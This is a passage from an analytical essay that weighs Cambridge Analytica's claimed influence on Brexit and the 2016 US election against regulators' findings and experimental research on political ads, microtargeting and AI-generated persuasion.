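| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
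| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

Someone who appeared in all of these files would have had about 4,100 data points, but at most 30 million people could have appeared in all of them. Most adults had far fewer data points. Only ten of the data points were psychographic, and most of the rest were consumer data that any campaign could buy.

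The ICO found internal messages in which the firm's employees doubted the accuracy of its predictions and worried that its public claims didn't match its actual work.

The ICO also concluded that, after matching GSR's data to voter records, the firm used machine learning to produce further scores, including for partisanship, and applied these to everyone in its database. The likes it drew on included "the Bible", "National Rifle Association" and "Obama the worst president in US history". Liking that last page reveals a good deal about how someone will vote, and a campaign can use that information without a personality score. GSR's data could therefore have been useful for ordinary targeting even if the personality scores were not.

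The firm used these scores to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign could target. The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign used GSR's data, or which parts of it, but suspected that some of the data had played a part in the 2016 presidential election. Its evidence was limited despite the 700 terabytes, because several devices were encrypted or damaged and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. Employees had also searched for and deleted GSR data in early 2016, after Facebook complained, and deleted more in April 2017, including a database called "kogan_import". The ICO's failure to link the data to a particular campaign is therefore only weak evidence that no campaign used it.

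Denham's office was also investigating whether the firm had handled personal data lawfully, so it didn't measure whether any advertisement persuaded anyone.

Much of the British press nevertheless treated the letter as clearing the firm. Ian Lucas, a former MP who had sat on the committee that investigated the firm, objected in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (2020) that the ICO had promised a full report but delivered a letter of limited scope, and that the headlines ignored what the letter said about Facebook data in the United States. He was right that the letter did not exonerate the firm, since Denham wrote that its data practices were poor enough that they would probably have led to further action if it had stayed in business. But Lucas also wrote that the ICO had "finally confirmed" the use of the data to support Trump, when it had only said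 that it suspected this.

Sceptics have also read too much into the letter. *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled* (Clarke, 2020) states that the ICO had found from internal emails that the firm couldn't accurately predict personalities. The emails showed only that employees doubted the firm could do this, and the ICO gave no figure for accuracy.

Outsiders have had little chance to check. In January 2021 an MP asked Denham why there was no full report. She replied that the letter was extensive, that her office had already published three other reports, and that it would share the evidence in response to a proper request, as it had with the US Federal Trade Commission (*Online harms and the ethics of data*, 2021). The FEC's lawyers had made a formal request in December 2019, but the ICO told them in March 2020 that it could not legally share what it held. The lawyers had still not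 seen the firm's records when they recommended closing the case in August 2021.

### The EU referendum

After the UK voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, many people came to believe that Cambridge Analytica had helped cause the result. In his declaration, Nix quotes Wylie as saying that the firm had played an "absolutely pivotal role".

The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave. The firm appears to have analysed UKIP membership data for Leave.EU, one of the campaign groups, but the work went no further. The Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, had reached much the same conclusion in 2018 and found that the firm and Leave.EU never agreed a contract. GSR's data could not have helped, because the files it gave SCL were about American voters.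 SCL and GSR had considered doing the same for British voters in 2014, but they do not appear to have gone ahead.

AggregateIQ's relationship with SCL remains in dispute. AggregateIQ placed Facebook ads for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign. In 2021 MPs asked Denham about newly published documents from Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica director, that seemed to show the two firms were closer than the ICO had described. Denham said the documents might be relevant but that her office had found no close relationship between the firms at the time of the referendum. According to the ICO, AggregateIQ used Facebook's standard tools for Vote Leave, building lookalike audiences from data the campaign supplied. A closer business relationship with SCL would matter for other reasons, but it wouldn't make these ads psychographic.

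### Voters marked for "deterrence"

In September 2020 Channel 4 News reported on a leaked copy of the Trump campaign's 2016 voter database. It covered nearly 200 million Americans and sorted voters in the battleground states into groups, one of which was labeled "Deterrence". About 3.5 million Black Americans were in that group, far more than their share of the population would predict. Cambridge Analytica employees had worked alongside RNC staff on the campaign's digital team. According to an internal Cambridge Analytica document described by Channel 4, the campaign had aimed a video attacking Clinton at African Americans in Georgia. Brad Parscale, who ran the digital campaign, had earlier said he was nearly certain that it had not targeted African Americans.

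The label is good evidence that someone on the campaign wanted these people to stay at home. If the document is accurate, the video suggests that the campaign acted on this at least once. Neither shows that anyone stayed at home as a result. A campaign can label millions of people but show ads to only some of them, and those who see an ad may ignore it.

Channel 4 stressed that Black turnout had fallen since 2012 in some of the areas the campaign targeted. But Barack Obama was on the ballot in 2012 and not in 2016, so a fall was likely with or without the ads. Clarke makes this point and quotes Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought any effect of the ads was probably small compared with the effect of closing polling stations or passing restrictive voting laws. Comparing turnout among people marked for deterrence with turnout among everyone else wouldn't show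 whether the ads worked either. If the campaign had picked out Clinton supporters who were already unsure whether to vote, more of them would have stayed at home anyway. A useful comparison would need similar people whom the campaign had left alone, ideally chosen at random.

The campaign could have drawn up such a list without psychographics. Several southern states record voters' race at registration. A campaign can combine that with each person's voting history and predicted party support to find Black Democrats who don't always vote.

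## How far political ads move votes, and what tailoring adds

In May 2018, the Senate Judiciary Committee heard a warning about Cambridge Analytica from Christopher Wylie and testimony from Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University who studies how campaigns use voter data. In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), Hersh said he doubted that the firm had manipulated voters in a way that affected the election.

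Hersh thinks persuasion is hard mainly because the effect of an ad fades quickly and someone who is open to an argument today may not be tomorrow. Campaigns also rarely learn which of their messages changed anyone's mind, because the ballot is secret and public records show only whether a person voted.

He also doubted that extra data adds much to the voter file. Boat owners, for example, are more likely than others to be Republicans. But if a campaign already knows that someone is a 55-year-old white man in a wealthy, Republican-leaning seaside town, it can guess his party, and learning that he owns a boat adds little.

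At the Concordia Summit, Nix had described a target audience for Ted Cruz: likely voters who cared about gun rights, whose choice of candidate the firm couldn't predict, and who scored very low in neuroticism and quite low in openness in its model. Hersh pointed out that a campaign's uncertainty about a voter is a poor sign that the voter is persuadable. The voter may have decided long ago without leaving any trace in the data.

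Finally, a targeted message can backfire when it reaches the wrong voters. The campaign models Hersh had studied were wrong about which voters were Black or Hispanic 25 to 30 percent of the time, and he expected predictions of personality to be worse. He and a colleague had found in experiments that voters punish a candidate whose appeal is plainly meant for another group, often enough to cancel the gains among the intended audience. This may apply less to psychographics, because the mismatch is harder to notice. An ad addressed to gun owners is obviously not for everyone, but a calm voter who sees an ad written for anxious voters may just find it a bit overwrought.

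Hersh admitted that he was uncertain, because nobody outside the firm knew exactly what it had done. In written answers after the hearing, he added that Wylie, as research director, was the person most likely to have evidence that the methods worked, but that Wylie had produced no validation studies or experiments.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Researchers have tested Hersh's view of persuasion many times. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left similar ones alone. The average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine experiments of their own, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact, and the average was again zero. Contacting voters long before election day did have effects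 when they were measured immediately, but these faded. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and canvassing, so they are only indirect evidence about Facebook ads.

For *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race in 59 survey experiments on 34,000 people. They randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or an unrelated one, then asked what they thought of the candidates. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and intended votes by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect on intended votes was too small to distinguish from zero. Effects were similarly small in battleground states and elsewhere, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They were also small in primaries, where Hersh had expected voters to be easier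 to move because they can't simply follow their party.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) measured whether people voted, rather than what they said in a survey just after watching an ad. During the 2020 election, a progressive group spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Trump and for Joe Biden. The ads ran for eight months in five battleground states. The experiment covered 2 million persuadable voters who didn't follow politics closely, and a randomly chosen control group did not get the ads.

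The programme had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, though the fall could easily be chance. The difference between the two effects was barely statistically significant. Because ballots are secret, the experiment could not show whether anyone switched candidates.

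For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues instead removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of people chosen at random from 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge. However, most of the presidential ads had gone to the parties' own supporters, and many asked for money, so the study is a weak test of whether ads can persuade undecided voters.

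Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 of their own ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. The ads differed in persuasiveness by small but useful amounts, and common theories of what makes an ad persuasive did little to predict which would do best. A campaign can therefore gain something by testing its ads and showing everyone the most persuasive one. Tailoring adds to this only if it persuades more voters than that single ad would.

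### What tailoring adds

Ben Tappin and colleagues made this comparison in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They first tested messages about immigration and a universal basic income, and used machine learning to estimate which message worked best on which kind of person. They then recruited new participants, more than 5,000 according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Some saw the message predicted to work best on them, some saw a message chosen at random, some saw the message that had tested best overall, and a control group saw none of these.

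The targeted messages moved opinions about 70 percent more than the alternatives on average, although most of the advantage came from the immigration messages. Knowing a single attribute, such as party affiliation, was enough. MIT Sloan reported that combining ideology, age and moral values added no further benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," apparently referring to the use of several attributes rather than to targeting in general. The gains were smaller in a further experiment, where the team used people's attributes to choose which policy to talk to them about.

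This is the best experimental evidence that targeting political messages can help, but it offers little support for Cambridge Analytica's approach. Campaigns have known voters' party affiliation, or been able to guess it, for decades. The gain also came from testing messages on real people beforehand, rather than from a psychologist's assumptions about what introverts would like.

Kalla and Broockman describe a similar success in the field. Working America, a group that canvasses working-class voters, ran early experiments to find out which people its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on similar people. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition, which is a large gain.

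The evidence for matching ads to personality is weaker. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports studies in which British participants filled in an openness questionnaire and rated the persuasiveness of ten real political ads from Facebook on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model scored how much each ad's text would appeal to people high in openness. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between person and ad. When ChatGPT rewrote the ads to suit people high or low in openness, the drop was 0.03 points. With the older GPT-3 it was 0.01 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

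Simchon and colleagues argue that such small effects add up. In a simulation, they estimated that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad rose past the midpoint of the scale. But people can find an ad persuasive without changing their minds, especially if they already agreed with it. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41. This suggests that the ratings are informative, but they still can't be converted into votes.

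The same group's *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 432 to 669 people each. Participants again rated ads matched to their openness as more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned them that the ad seemed tailored to them. So the matching effect appears to be real, at least for ratings. But the researchers recruited only people in the top or bottom 30 percent for openness and had everyone's questionnaire answers, whereas Cambridge Analytica had noisy guesses about people who were mostly near the middle.

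### Personalised messages and conversations written by AI

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it cheap to write a different message for every voter. They have also let researchers test tailoring far more thoroughly than anyone could in 2016.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that gave GPT-4 each participant's demographic and political details and had it write that person a message on a political issue. The tailored messages shifted support by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for messages written without personal details, but the difference could be due to chance. Varying the number and type of details did not change the overall pattern, and they concluded that the persuasive power of these models may lie in their generic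 messages.

Later experiments tested conversations with chatbots. A chatbot that answers someone's objections is in a sense adapting to them, which is easy to confuse with personalisation, but it needs no prior information about them to do so. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the two effects separately in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which 19 models talked with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversations changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than written messages did, depending on the model. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one percentage point.

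PsyPost (2026), however, describes experiments in which neither personalised messages nor interactive chats changed attitudes more than a single generic message. Motivational interviewing, a counselling technique the chatbot used to draw out people's own reasons for changing, was often the least effective method.

The strongest result for personalisation comes from a debating experiment that Carrella and colleagues summarise. People who debated GPT-4 when it had some personal information about them had roughly 80 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position than people who debated another human. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over humans shrank considerably. The 80 percent figure compares an AI with a person, so it overstates what the information alone contributed.

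In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot live readings of people's heart rate and pupil size so it could tailor its arguments to them. People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and in 12 of 46 without. But only 24 people took part, and the researchers removed the instruction to adapt to the person's state along with the readings, so the readings may not explain the whole difference.

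Most of this research measures opinions, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. In the larger of its two experiments, people who had just talked with an AI about the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked with one about a neutral topic. None of the eight strategies in that experiment relied on a personality profile, and the best and worst differed by only 7.5 points. Participants were paid to talk for about seven minutes, which is more attention than most Facebook ads get.

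Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. This is a reason to be cautious about all the tailoring experiments, including those that found no effect. Personality matching may have little effect on opinions but more on what people do, as the beauty and crossword campaigns described earlier might suggest. No randomised experiment seems to have tested this with votes.

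### Evidence that targeted ads did affect 2016

Some researchers who studied the 2016 election directly think that Facebook ads mattered. In *Politics in the facebook era*, Liberini, Redoano and colleagues (2025) estimated how heavily campaigns targeted different audiences from the prices Facebook charged to reach them, since competition for an audience raises its price. They matched these prices to survey data on how similar people voted. Heavier targeting was associated with less support for Hillary Clinton among Democrats, and with more switching to Trump among Republicans and residents of swing states. They concluded that Trump benefited most.

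The prices don't show which ads anyone saw. Campaigns also tend to concentrate on the same voters in every medium, so an audience that was expensive to reach on Facebook may also have seen more television ads and had more visits from canvassers. The method also doesn't distinguish ads based on personality from ads based on age or party.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) has better data on exposure. About 13,500 people installed a tool that recorded the ads they saw during the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers classed 59,771 of these ads as voter suppression, such as calls to boycott the election or false information about how to vote. All came from groups that had not reported their spending, including the Russian Internet Research Agency. The ads went disproportionately to non-white voters in majority-minority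 counties in battleground states.

The team then checked official turnout records. It weighted people who had seen a suppression ad and people who had not, so that the two groups matched on 35 characteristics, including past voting. Of those who had seen an ad, 65.89 percent voted, compared with 67.75 percent of those who had not. Among non-white voters in the most heavily targeted places, the gap was 17.3 percentage points.

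Kim and colleagues write that the average gap of 1.86 points amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. But that is 1.86 percent of about 250 million people, roughly the entire voting-age population, so the figure would be right only if every adult had seen one of the ads.

The gap may also be partly an artefact. Advertisers and Facebook's software chose who saw the ads, and they may have picked people who were less likely to vote in ways that the 35 characteristics miss. The team tested for this by checking that the ads did not "affect" turnout in 2012, before anyone had seen them, which is reassuring. However, turnout among people who saw the ads was not significantly lower than among people who saw only other political ads or none at all. A gap of 17 points is also hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which eight months of ads lowered turnout among Trump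 leaners by an estimated 0.3 points, or at most a few times that after allowing for error.

Still, suppression may not work like persuasion. Hersh told senators that he knew of no experiments on discouraging people from voting, and that discouraging them might be easier than encouraging them, according to Tufts Now. Kim and colleagues' results make that more plausible, but they concern race, place and Facebook's interest categories, not personality.

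David Goldstein, chief executive of the political consultancy Tovo Labs according to Quartz, ran what he presented as a test of targeting in six Alabama districts during the December 2017 special Senate election. His firm sent Republicans links to conservative leaders who had condemned their candidate, Roy Moore, and tried to bring out Democrats for Doug Jones. According to Crooks and Liars' *Swinging A US Senate Race In Alabama, Kremlin-Style Isn't Illegal* (2019), written by a participant in a separate online operation against Moore, the firm reported raising turnout among Democrats by 3.9 percent and cutting it among conservative Republicans by 4.4 percent.

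These effects would be far larger than those in the two-million-person experiment, but six districts are too few to average out local differences. The election was also unusual. Mic's *Black women fueled a grassroots movement in Alabama* reported that groups there spent nearly $4 million on ads and organising aimed at Black voters alone. Turnout passed 40 percent, when the state had predicted 25. If more of that effort went to Goldstein's districts, it could explain the Democratic gains he reported. His firm also had a financial interest in the result, because it was selling the service it was testing. And it had to estimate who the conservative Republicans were, since Alabama doesn't register voters by party.

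### How small an effect could have decided the election

Clinton would have won if she had carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. She needed all three, because any one of them would have given Trump at least the 270 electoral votes required to win. The certified results were very close. Each voter who switched from Trump to Clinton would have cut the margin by two votes, so she could have won each state if voters equal to just over half the margin had switched.

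| State | Trump's margin | Switched votes needed | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | 5,353 | 0.11% |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 22,147 | 0.36% |
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 11,375 | 0.38% |
| Total | 77,744 | 38,875 | 0.28% |

The "Deterrence" label suggests someone wanted to keep Clinton's supporters at home. A campaign that did only that would have needed to sway about twice as many people as one that switched her supporters to Trump, because each person who stayed home would have lowered Clinton's total by one vote without raising Trump's.

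The effect needed depends on how many people the ads reached. If the ads reached 1 million voters in the three states, divided among the states in the right proportions, they had to switch 3.9 percent of those voters. If they reached 4 million, they had to switch about 1 percent, and if they reached all 13.9 million, 0.28 percent.

Most of the experiments described above can't rule out an effect of 0.28 percentage points. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated that a single ad had an effect of 0.7 points. If that is right and the effect lasted until election day, reaching 5.6 million people would have been enough to change the result. So Trump's advertising as a whole quite possibly decided the election. His rallies may also have done so, as may the FBI director's statements about Clinton's emails, which Hersh thought were a more likely cause. Because 39,000 people could change the result, almost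 anything that moved a few voters in a thousand was decisive, and many things probably moved that many.

But without Cambridge Analytica, Trump's campaign would have spent its money on other ads. Psychographics can be credited with the result only if matching ads to personality won at least 38,875 more votes than those other ads would have.

Suppose that knowing everyone's personality perfectly would have improved the ads by 70 percent, as much as Tappin and colleagues gained from targeting on immigration and basic income. This assumption is generous, since party affiliation was enough to produce their gain. The improvement would add 0.49 points to an effect of 0.7, and the campaign would have had to reach 7.9 million people. With scores as weak as Kogan's, only about a fifth of the improvement would remain, or 0.1 points, and the campaign would have had to reach about 40 million people in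 three states where 13.9 million voted.

Voters see more than one ad, but the effects of separate ads probably don't simply add up. If they did, three or four per person would close that gap. In Aggarwal and colleagues' study, eight months of advertising produced a difference in turnout of only 0.7 points between the two candidates' supporters, and that was the effect of the whole programme, not the extra gain from tailoring.
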